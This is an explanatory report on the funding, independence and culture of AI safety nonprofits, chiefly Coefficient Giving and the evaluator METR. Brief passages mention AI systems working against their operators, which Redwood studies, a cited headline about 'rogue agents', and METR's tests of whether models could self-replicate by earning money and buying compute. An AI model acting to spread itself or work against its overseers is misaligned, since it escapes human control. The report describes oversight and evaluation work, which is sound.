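# Building trust in AI safety research: nonprofits, funders and public advocates

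## The organisations, their money and what trust means

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence, especially from the most capable systems. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, develop these systems and do some of the safety work themselves. A small set of nonprofits does much of the rest. They test AI models, measure and forecast AI progress, advise governments and campaign for rules, mostly with money from a few philanthropic sources. Legislators and journalists can rarely check the companies' claims themselves, so they rely on these groups. Since September 2026, AI companies have also been asking some of the groups to act as independent checks. Whether the groups deserve that reliance depends on who pays them, what they get to see, what they are free to publish and what they want.

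People disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from the simplest definition, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They argue that researchers in the field don't use the term that way, and tend to define their goal by catastrophic risks from future systems. The simplest definition would include research on bias in hiring software, but most people would call that AI ethics, and the AI safety and AI ethics groups have often been at odds.

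The organisations differ in what they produce. Evaluators test models or developers' safety practices and report what they find. METR, a leading evaluator in Berkeley, takes no payment from the companies whose models it tests. Forecasting and measurement groups study how fast the technology is advancing; AI Impacts, for example, surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers. Policy institutes such as RAND, an American research organisation with a long history of defence work, write for governments. Campaign groups argue in public for a particular outcome, and the Future of Life Institute is known for its open letters. Other organisations are funders, and the largest by far is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025).

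Many groups do more than one of these jobs. The Future of Life Institute, for example, also makes grants. Mixing roles is legal and common, but when a group that campaigns also publishes research, readers will reasonably wonder whether its demands came before its findings.

### How the field grew

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. For about a decade these two and a few others made up most of the field. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's intellectual roots to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing on advanced AI as a threat to human survival, and dates its start as a formal research area to the mid-2010s.

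The dates in *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) fit that account. A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 led to an open letter on safe and beneficial AI that more than 8,000 people signed. Between December 2014 and November 2017, at least eight new research groups and public bodies appeared, some of them closer to AI ethics than to safety. A partnership that came to include over 90 companies and nonprofits also formed in that period. OpenAI, one of these groups, began as a nonprofit and is now among the companies that the others try to monitor.

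Much of AI safety's early money and many of its early staff came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to direct money and careers by estimated benefit. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave a large sum to EA causes, including AI safety, through the FTX Future Fund. His exchange went bankrupt that November and the fund dissolved. The field kept growing, largely outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers who feared that AI could threaten human survival built their own intellectual ecosystem, avoiding academia's drawbacks but perhaps also losing some of its strengths.

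### Experts with a say in policy

Political scientists call a group like this an epistemic community, meaning a network of experts whose recognised knowledge of a subject gives them a claim to be heard on policy about it. Its members share principles, beliefs about what causes what, standards for valid evidence, and a policy project. The nuclear weapons scientists and strategists who helped bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty are a standard example.

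The political scientist Mai'a Cross identified five conditions under which such a community is more likely to persuade. In Belfield's summary they are:

1. The issue is uncertain and politically salient.
2. The community has access to decision-makers, and understands them and the other actors.
3. The policy field is coherent. Respected quantitative data exist, the issue involves technical systems, and the community's goals are compatible with the norms of existing institutions.
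4. The community aims at an early or technocratic phase of the policy process.
5. Others find it credible, and its coalition is more cohesive and more certain than its competitors'.

Belfield judged that all five broadly held for AI researchers and campaigners in 2020, and expected the window to shrink as the issue became less novel and more political. He was judging as an insider, since he worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and disclosed a fellowship at another of the new centres on his list. His "AI community" was wider than the safety field and included Google employees protesting against military contracts.

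Later evidence on the five conditions is mixed. On access, Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, cited a bipartisan Senate roadmap with a section on safeguarding against AI risks as a sign of the community's political relevance. On cohesion, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and found them more divided on important questions than an outsider might infer. That division is a handicap under Cross's fifth condition, but it could also reassure someone deciding whom to believe, because experts who disagree openly are less likely to be repeating a party line.

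The two readings differ because Cross's conditions are about influence, and a community could meet all five and still be wrong. ANU RegNet's *AI governance and epistemic community theory* outlines an attempt to refine the theory to help policymakers decide when they ought to defer to AI experts, which is much closer to the question of trust.

### A close-knit culture and a proposed remedy

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) asked how this community forms and sustains itself. They analysed four settings where its members recruit, argue and publish: web forums together with career advising, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one. These groups shared an interest in EA, in existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) and in longtermism,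 the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and spends evenings on safety papers posted to the same forums. Members then spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, so the community's ideas reach global debate by several routes. Ahmed and colleagues argue that nobody can evaluate the community's claims properly without understanding its culture, which combines moral conviction with claims to knowledge, though they don't claim that the ideas are false.

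The study gives a good reason to ask who checks this field's work, but it can't show that the field is more closed than others. It deliberately doesn't examine parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth, and most disciplines also recruit students, talk among themselves and hand out prizes. Bo and colleagues provide a little evidence on this point. In their survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, most of them academics, the technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than the rest. They also describe a field that has broadened in response to its critics, for example into technical work on AI governance.

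In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) largely agrees with Ahmed and colleagues, whom he reads as diagnosing a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. He proposes a code of eight principles to make up for it. Authors would disclose their funding, conflicts of interest and any privileged access to models. Independent researchers would try at least once to break each major safety claim, and funders would set aside perhaps 5 to 10% of their safety research budgets to pay for these attempts.

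Navaie's evidence that the field needs the code is suggestive but thin. In a pilot, he coded ten alignment papers himself. Nine discussed their limitations in substance, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external adversarial test of its central claim. With only ten papers, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%. A paper also can't cite a replication that comes after it, so the measure misses later checks. In a second exercise, he scored eight influential papers, and all eight got zero on the principle that covers full reporting, funding and conflicts of interest. Seven of them came from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind, so the result is mostly about company research. He also writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but his table gives it partial marks in three of the four groups. He calls the code a proposal that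 still needs validation.

### Four kinds of independence

When a nonprofit calls itself independent it could mean at least four things, and it can have one of them without the others.

Financial independence is the easiest kind to check. US charities file a public annual return, Form 990, that shows their income and spending, and private foundations list their grants in their own returns. The public copy of a charity's return usually omits donors' names, so an outsider often has to search funders' grant records or rely on what the charity chooses to publish. Gifts in kind, such as free computing credits, are easy to miss. The share of a group's budget that a funder provides matters as much as who the funder is, because a group that gets most of its income from one foundation may hesitate to annoy it even if the foundation never asks for anything.

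An evaluator that turns down company money still needs the company's permission to test an unreleased model. This affects the evaluator's operational independence, which is its freedom to choose what to examine, when, and with which tools and people. Outsiders can check whether the published evaluation states which version of the model the evaluator had access to, for how long, and with which internal documents. The contract governing this access usually stays private.

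Editorial independence concerns who decides what gets published. To judge it, a reader needs to know whether the company saw a draft, and whether it could only remove confidential material or could also contest the conclusions. An evaluator that has already published findings unwelcome to its host has given better evidence of independence than one that only promises it would. A run of favourable reports is much harder to interpret, because outsiders can't tell whether the company behaved well or unfavourable findings were suppressed. Companies also worry that evaluators will leak their secrets, and the terms that reassure them often make legislators suspicious.

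The work of Ahmed and colleagues bears mainly on social independence, which is freedom from the pull of friends, former colleagues, possible future employers and a shared outlook. Outsiders can look up career histories and board memberships, but no disclosure form lists shared assumptions, and people may not notice that they hold them. Social independence is probably the hardest kind of independence for the AI safety field to demonstrate, because its members move so freely between companies, nonprofits and funders.

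### What US tax law allows

Advocacy also has legal limits, which in the United States depend on the type of nonprofit. A 501(c)(3) charity can offer its donors a tax deduction, but in exchange it must stay out of election campaigns and limit its lobbying. A 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation can't offer the deduction, but it may lobby without limit (Congressional Research Service, 2010). It may also do some campaign work, as long as that isn't its primary activity. Some groups set up one of each.

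By default a charity may not make lobbying a "substantial part" of its activities, a phrase with no number attached. Concern about that test led Congress to add an alternative in 1976, according to Tax Notes. Under section 501(h) of the tax code a charity can choose a spending limit instead, by filing a short form with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out the scale, and a June 2026 white paper from Political Law Briefing (2026) gives the same brackets. For a charity that spends $10 million a year on its exempt purposes, the sum runs as follows:

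| Part of annual spending | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $8.5 million | 5% | $425,000 |
| Total: $10 million | | $650,000 |

The charity may spend at most a quarter of its allowance, $162,500, on grassroots lobbying, meaning appeals to the public to act on specific legislation. If it spent $750,000 on lobbying in a year, it would owe $25,000, a 25% tax on the $100,000 above its allowance. It would lose its tax exemption only if its lobbying averaged more than 150% of the allowance over four years. The allowance stops growing at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year, so one that spends $100 million may spend just 1% of that on lobbying.

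These limits are less restrictive than they seem. The legal definition of lobbying is narrow, so a research group can have considerable influence on policy and report almost no lobbying. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025) counts a message to a legislator as direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. Nonpartisan research generally doesn't count, even when it argues for a position, as long as it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to judge for themselves. A reply to a committee's written request for technical advice doesn't count either. Since the definition covers only legislation, a charity can also advise a government agency on the agency's own rules without using any of its lobbying allowance.

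Private foundations, the charities through which wealthy donors often give, have no such allowance. The IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* classes any money a foundation spends on lobbying as a taxable expenditure. A foundation can still support a public charity that lobbies. It can give a general support grant, which the charity may spend as it chooses. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* confirms that such a grant isn't taxed even if the charity later uses it to lobby, provided the foundation didn't earmark it for lobbying. The foundation can also fund a specific project, up to the cost of the parts that aren't lobbying, under the rule in the IRS's *Specific project grants*. If a $500,000 project includes $100,000 of lobbying, the foundation can give up to $400,000.

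A grant to a 501(c)(4) is more trouble because the foundation must exercise what the IRS calls "expenditure responsibility", which means tracking how the recipient spends the money and reporting on it. Even then, the grant can't pay for lobbying. A study of model behaviour raises none of these problems, so research is simpler for a foundation to fund. A group that wants to spend freely on passing a bill usually has to look for individual donors who will give without a tax deduction.

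## Coefficient Giving: a field with one dominant funder

Much of the foundation money behind AI safety comes from a married couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. Tuna left her job as a Wall Street Journal reporter in 2011 to work on giving their fortune away. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own and makes nearly all of its grants on the advice of Coefficient Giving, a separate organisation in San Francisco that Tuna chairs.

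Coefficient grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and became independent under the name Open Philanthropy in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). By then it had been funding AI safety for two years. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Alexander Berger, now Coefficient's chief executive, and his colleague Emily Oehlsen, describes how uncertain those years were. In 2016 the organisation saw a 10% or greater chance that by 2036 there would be transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but it had little idea what to do about it. As late as 2020 Luke Muehlhauser, who runs its AI policy grants, wrote that he couldn't tell whether tighter regulation would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it.

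Coefficient Giving paid for academic research, new institutions and training, and let grantees choose their own approach. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger describes a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student-run summer programme that would become ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS). The first cohort had five fellows and cohorts now have around 100, he writes, and MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A much larger early grant went to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, which received $30 million from the couple's foundation in 2017, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*.

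Neither Tuna nor Berger was enthusiastic about the AI programme at first. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna says that she cared most about global health for most of her time in philanthropy, and that she was persuaded by watching AI progress and trusting the colleagues closest to it. Berger was also sceptical, and each year expected progress to slow down. The AI programme therefore depended for years on the judgement of a few staff members, whose superiors trusted them without fully sharing their views.

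Coefficient Giving took its current name in November 2025. It announced that its programmes would become funds open to other donors, and invited anyone giving more than $250,000 a year to get in touch (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Donors other than Good Ventures contributed over $200 million in 2025, out of total giving of just over $1 billion. But most of the outside money so far has gone to global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, so opening the funds to them has done little yet to change who pays for AI safety.

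### How big a share

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it accounts for "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy but gives no percentage. Its figures allow a rough calculation. It puts climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023 and estimates that this was about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024. That makes the AI safety total $450–750 million, and Coefficient's $168 million would be 22–37% of it.

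An outside tally gives a much higher share. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving grants, lists eleven funders and warns that many of its numbers are best guesses. The largest are:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
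| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |

Coefficient supplied about 70% of the listed money in 2025, even if its own figure of $351 million replaces the bulletin's $400 million. Its share would fall to about 56% on the expected figures for 2026, because other funders are growing even faster. The tally leaves out individual donors and counts some money twice where one funder gives to another. But it covers the organisations whose main work is making grants, so the higher share is probably closer to the truth for a nonprofit seeking funding.

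Another figure in circulation, $336 million, is a poor guide to Coefficient's spending on AI safety. It comes from a third-party analysis, quoted by Longterm Wiki, which said that Open Philanthropy had spent about that much on AI safety since 2017, out of $2.8 billion in total. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article critical of the field's funding, uses the figure once for AI safety research and once for everything Coefficient has given to any cause since 2011. The second use is wrong, since Coefficient had directed over $4 billion by late 2025. The first is hard to reconcile with the funder's own accounts, by which 2024 alone would make up half of the $336 million.

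### How a grant is made

Coefficient chooses causes by three criteria: how many people a problem affects and how badly, how little money it already attracts, and how much difference more money could make. Within a cause, most grants begin with its staff looking for projects, though it sometimes publishes a call for proposals. A $40 million call in early 2025 set out priority research directions for technical safety and helped raise Coefficient's spending on such research from $46 million to $157 million in a year, across more than 200 grants.

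A programme officer then investigates. In global health, the officer can estimate how many years of healthy life a dollar buys. Coefficient says such estimates are less helpful for reducing the chance of a rare catastrophe, so AI grants depend more on intermediate goals, ranking and the officer's judgement. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

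Grants can provide general support or fund a particular project. General support gives a group more operational independence, because the group can drop a failing study or start an awkward one without asking the funder. That freedom lasts only until renewal, when the funder decides whether it liked the results. In recent renewals, Coefficient staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their operators, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

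Redwood's tax filings show how uneven this kind of income can be. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while it spent $2.9 million. The article treats this as a sign of fragility, but the drop may partly reflect bookkeeping, since charities often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year a donor promises it. Still, Redwood's assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years, and a group in that position has good reason to keep its largest donor in mind.

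Coefficient increasingly helps to create the groups it funds. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, and its *Project Tailwind* seeks founders for ambitious new organisations. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* explains that funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they would like to see. In his letter, Berger warns against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". That will be harder to avoid with organisations that Coefficient helped to create.

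### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) divides its money differently. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds it, but several outside advisers, called recommenders, judge the applications. In what SFF calls the S-process, each recommender estimates the value of each additional dollar to a group, which usually falls as the group receives more money. An algorithm then uses these estimates to allocate the money.

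A simplified version shows the logic. Suppose Ana and Ben have $600,000 to allocate between them, in slices of $100,000. They score what each successive slice would be worth to three groups:

| Recommender and group | 1st slice | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: research lab | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Ana: think tank | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ana: campaign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: research lab | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
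| Ben: think tank | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben: campaign | 9 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

The algorithm alternates between them, starting with Ana, and gives each slice to the group where that person scores it highest, given what the group already has. Ana's first slice goes to the lab (10) and Ben's to the campaign (9). Their second slices go to the same groups (8 and 7). Ana now values a third slice for the lab at 5 and a first slice for the think tank at 7, so the think tank gets it. Ben valued the think tank's first slice at 6, but Ana has already funded it. He values a second at only 3, so his third slice goes to the campaign (4). The lab ends up with $200,000, the think tank with $100,000 and the campaign with $300,000.

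If Ana had controlled the whole budget, the lab would have received $400,000, the think tank $200,000 and the campaign nothing. Under this system, one strong supporter is enough to keep a group running, even if everyone else thinks it worthless. One flaw in the example is that the totals depend on who goes first. If Ben did, the lab and the campaign would swap totals. Smaller slices would reduce this effect. Ben could also gain by understating his interest in the think tank and leaving Ana to fund it.

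Recommenders also have little time. After three turns as a recommender, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he couldn't seriously investigate all the promising applicants, even though he worked well beyond the required hours. SFF also remains small, with 89 grants worth $35 million in 2025. Lightcone Commons, a new fund with initial money from both Tallinn and Moskovitz, plans to run the S-process four times a year with less work for everyone.

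### The case against one large funder

Critics of concentrated funding worry first about self-censorship. An adviser to major donors wrote in July 2026 that he had sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. Such self-censorship is very hard to measure because a study that a group quietly dropped leaves no record.

There is better evidence that a dominant funder's blind spots affect the whole field, because Coefficient has admitted to some. It says it was slow to see that more capable AI had made technical safety research more productive, and it credits a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, with paying for some of that work before Coefficient caught up. It also says Good Ventures passes up some opportunities it considers outstanding, and that some conservative policy groups may not be a good fit.

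*Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Coefficient declined a $1 million request from Coordinal Research, whose founder wrote afterwards that applicants face "effectively one big funder". His case is less clear than it sounds, because AI companies had meanwhile released features similar to his tools. But his general point fits a sensible test the donor adviser proposed, which is whether anyone else could become the majority funder if the main funder withdrew. The adviser thinks no one could for many of Coefficient's grantees.

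The adviser used this to argue for a second large funder, saying he would prefer two Coefficients of the current size to one twice as big. He argued that separate organisations would disagree more often than colleagues in one office, and that one scandal couldn't bring down both. He disclosed that he runs an advisory firm and a small fund that could benefit from such a change.

He also acknowledged that new funders would poach scarce staff from existing ones and make worse decisions at first. More funders also give a bad project more chances to find a backer, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If each funder has a 5% chance of mistakenly backing a given harmful project, the chance that at least one backs it is nearly 10% with two funders and 54% with the fifteen or so peers that he thinks the money could support. The same arithmetic helps good projects. If each funder wrongly rejects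 40% of them, adding a second funder cuts the share that nobody backs from 40% to 16%.

Both calculations assume that funders make mistakes independently, which is the weak point in the case for a second funder like Coefficient. If the new funder hired from the same circles, it would repeat many of Coefficient's mistakes. The adviser proposed recruiting more widely, including from the roughly 260,000 aid workers who had recently lost their jobs.

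A critic surveyed how narrow those circles were while Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy. He went through the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of AI safety grant staff at five funders: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund. He found six people with any experience in philanthropy outside effective altruism. One had been a fundraiser for a decade, three had worked at mainstream nonprofits for a few years, and two had briefly held unrelated jobs there. None had made grants at a traditional foundation. He also counted four academic types for every political advocate on the teams, which he thought made them too fond of research.

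The critic had run an advocacy group that relied on the field's donors, so he wasn't neutral. LinkedIn profiles are also incomplete, although he sent the funders an advance copy and reported that their corrections didn't change his main point. His proposed remedy, written scoring rubrics, is less convincing. He had used them for homelessness grants, where a programme could earn points for each client who got health insurance. He concedes that AI policy has no such feedback, and a rubric with points for press mentions would reward publicity whether or not it influenced policy. Publishing criteria would at least show applicants what a funder cares about.

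Coefficient responds to the charge of conformity by saying that it pays people who disagree with it. It held an essay contest for work that might change its views on AI risk, and gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged them. It has also funded research groups, one of them at RAND, that reached opposing conclusions on whether language models make biological attacks easier. These are real examples, but Coefficient chose them itself, and they concern how large the risks are. Funding a group that thinks Coefficient's whole strategy is mistaken would be a harder test.

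Coefficient agrees with much of the criticism about concentrated funding. It says many of its best grantees don't want to get most of their budget from a single source, and it has sometimes matched other donors' gifts to help them diversify. It also advises more than 20 people who give significant amounts to AI safety. These donors add sources of funding, but when they follow Coefficient's recommendations, the same staff still choose which groups get the money. The S-process has the opposite limitation, because several people evaluate the groups but most of the money comes from Tallinn.

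A shortage of advisers may keep the field concentrated for some time, because donors in a hurry will naturally turn to the organisation that already has them. Coefficient's hiring post for its AI teams, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes dozens of philanthropists hoping to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety within several years, and a tiny number of advisers able to find projects for them.

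### When FTX failed

The field has already lost one large funder, the FTX Future Fund, whose collapse in November 2022 left a sizeable gap in funding for AI risk and pandemic prevention. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts the loss for AI safety at roughly $32 million a year. In the same period, Coefficient's available assets fell by half, then recovered to about a quarter below their peak. Neither funder caused the other's losses, but both depended on technology fortunes, and both shrank when grantees needed another funder.

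The field's survival after FTX collapsed is weak evidence that worries about dependence are exaggerated. FTX supplied a fairly small part of the money and had been giving for less than a year. Coefficient was there to take on some of its grantees, which left the field more dependent on Coefficient than before. If Coefficient failed, there would be no funder of comparable size to take on its grantees.

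### Funders' stakes in AI companies

Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. According to Forbes India, the stake was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025. The couple had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle early that year to direct any large return to philanthropy and, in Tuna's words, to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Forbes India also reported that neither they nor their foundation held shares in OpenAI.

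In September 2026, a viral post by Kevin Bass accused Anthropic of using alarming coverage of AI to raise the value of Moskovitz's shares, which would then help fund the company's supposedly independent evaluator. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the accusation without checking it. Moskovitz replied that the shares are held entirely in the foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Berger added that the shares had not gone to Coefficient itself.

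Those replies address personal enrichment, but they don't remove the institutional conflict. If the foundation owns the shares, the money it has for future grants grows with Anthropic's value, and a grantee that seriously damaged Anthropic's reputation would reduce that money. How much this matters depends on the size of the stake. Protos cites a Forbes estimate of at most 0.8% of the company, which would have been worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Good Ventures' latest filing shows total assets of $10.1 billion and doesn't list Anthropic by name, so outsiders can't settle the question.

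Coefficient has its own investments in AI and biosecurity. In autumn 2026 it promised future equity from these investments to a malaria charity, as Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced. The gains would fund bed nets rather than AI safety groups.

Personal ties between Coefficient and Anthropic complicate matters further. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes these ties and discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, though hostile to the arrangement, found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced Coefficient's grants.

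The same article reports that Tallinn led Anthropic's 2021 funding round and is the main funder of SaferAI, which scores AI companies on their safety practices. Anthropic regularly comes first, but SaferAI has downgraded it more than once, so Tallinn's funding hasn't prevented criticism. Readers should still know that an Anthropic investor funds the scores.

These stakes may soon look small. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) interviewed Berger for the news site Semafor shortly before the expected share offerings of Anthropic and OpenAI. An outside estimate put the resulting philanthropic wealth at $370 billion. Berger said that if donors spent 10% of that a year, they would give around $40 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. He said Coefficient is definitely not the "Anthropic Foundation" and that it also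 compares notes with the OpenAI Foundation. Smith nevertheless describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and one of the two main places the new money is likely to go.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Fortune (2026) reported in January that each was worth $3.7 billion, which would put their pledges at about $21 billion in total, or about 20 times what Coefficient gave to all causes in 2025. Chen (2026) writes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic had gone public by late November.

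TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* concludes from these figures that if AI shares fell sharply, the budget for checking AI companies would shrink just as the case for checking them grew. The prediction about the budget seems right, and Chen, who founded the grantmaking platform Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI too. Whether the case for checking AI companies would grow depends on why shares fell. Outside scrutiny would matter more after a disaster, but one of Chen's commenters suggested that the field might need less money if AI had simply stopped improving.

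The companies have also begun making grants directly. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic will pay for fellows to work inside nonprofits and will give at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each, plus free use of its Claude models. The programme is for nonprofits in general, so it has little effect on AI safety groups. The OpenAI Foundation matters more to the field. It expects to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, and the funder bulletin's guess is that $250 million of this will go to AI safety, which would make it the field's third-largest funder in its first year. The foundation's wealth is a large stake in OpenAI, and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the team responsible for AI safety.

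## METR: testing companies' models without taking their money

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it can't do most of its work without their cooperation. It began in 2022, when Beth Barnes left OpenAI after three years as a researcher there. She told Time that a neutral organisation should be developing tests for AI models. She had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, and expected to be more effective from outside. Barnes started alone, with a project called ARC Evals at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit. In December 2023 the project became a separate nonprofit called METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

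The group first tested whether a model could spread on its own by earning money, buying computing power and running more copies of itself. Its researchers gave each model every advantage they could, including carefully chosen prompts, tools and extra training. If a model still made no progress, they could be fairly confident that it wouldn't spread after release either.

In early 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic gave METR access to versions of GPT-4 and Claude, and some people took the work for an audit. METR later corrected them in a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, describing the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. Nondisclosure agreements covered everything, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect a release. METR also lacked the access for a proper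 evaluation. OpenAI supplied several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, and didn't let METR give the model extra training. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 documentation that a reliable judgement would require both the final version and the extra training.

The misunderstanding made both METR and the companies look better, so METR deserves some credit for correcting it. The episode also shows how a company can gain a reputation for outside scrutiny from tests that don't oblige it to do anything.

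### Rules on money and secrecy

METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for assessing risks from AI companies' systems. It hasn't accepted funding of any kind from AI companies, and its rules also forbid donations from employees of frontier AI companies and gifts made at their direction. METR promises to disclose, in each assessment of a company, any conflict of interest it couldn't remove.

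The rule on gifts from AI companies' employees used to be looser. METR was open to them if the donors weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The change matters because much of the new wealth of Anthropic's and OpenAI's staff depends on how the public sees their employers.

Companies still give METR free access to models and free tokens, the units of text they normally charge for. METR calls this support significant and uses it for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a company that cut METR off would take away some of its everyday tools. METR doesn't give the tokens' value in its public account of its funding, so outsiders can't easily judge how much a company could hurt METR by withdrawing them.

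METR's income was $13.6 million in 2024. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Donors may pay commitments over several years, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but METR is growing fast.

METR received its first large institutional grant in 2024 from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) lists the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott among the initiative's backers, neither of them a typical AI safety funder. The UK's AI Security Institute also supports METR, and the European AI Office pays it for technical advice. METR doesn't name Coefficient Giving among its supporters, though it says it has many others. It does list recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Tallinn,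 invested in Anthropic. METR's ban on company money therefore doesn't remove every financial link to a company it assesses.

Barnes has said that METR is short of researchers, not money. Business Standard reports that it had around 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. METR needs people who can find flaws in a company's arguments that its models are safe, and the companies want to hire the same people. This makes it hard for METR to be socially independent of them. Barnes came from OpenAI, as did Tom Cunningham, a senior economist METR hired in 2025. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a New York Times profile reprinted in The Indian Express, reports that METR's office is in a Berkeley coworking space with other AI safety groups. Critics have emphasized METR's ties to the companies more since it began sending staff to work inside them.

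METR also has to convince companies that it can keep secrets. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved with an unreleased model know whose it is, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". New staff practise answering sensitive questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

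The same policy restricts what staff may say about companies. They may point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but they may not comment based on private information. METR also asks them to leave sweeping comparisons, such as a claim that one company has nothing close to another's capabilities, to official communications. These rules make it easier for companies to share information, but they also mean that some of the people who know most about unreleased models can warn the public only through channels METR has negotiated with the developer.

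METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. After investigating with security consultants, METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

### How the time horizon works

METR is best known for a chart based on the 50% time horizon, a measure that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

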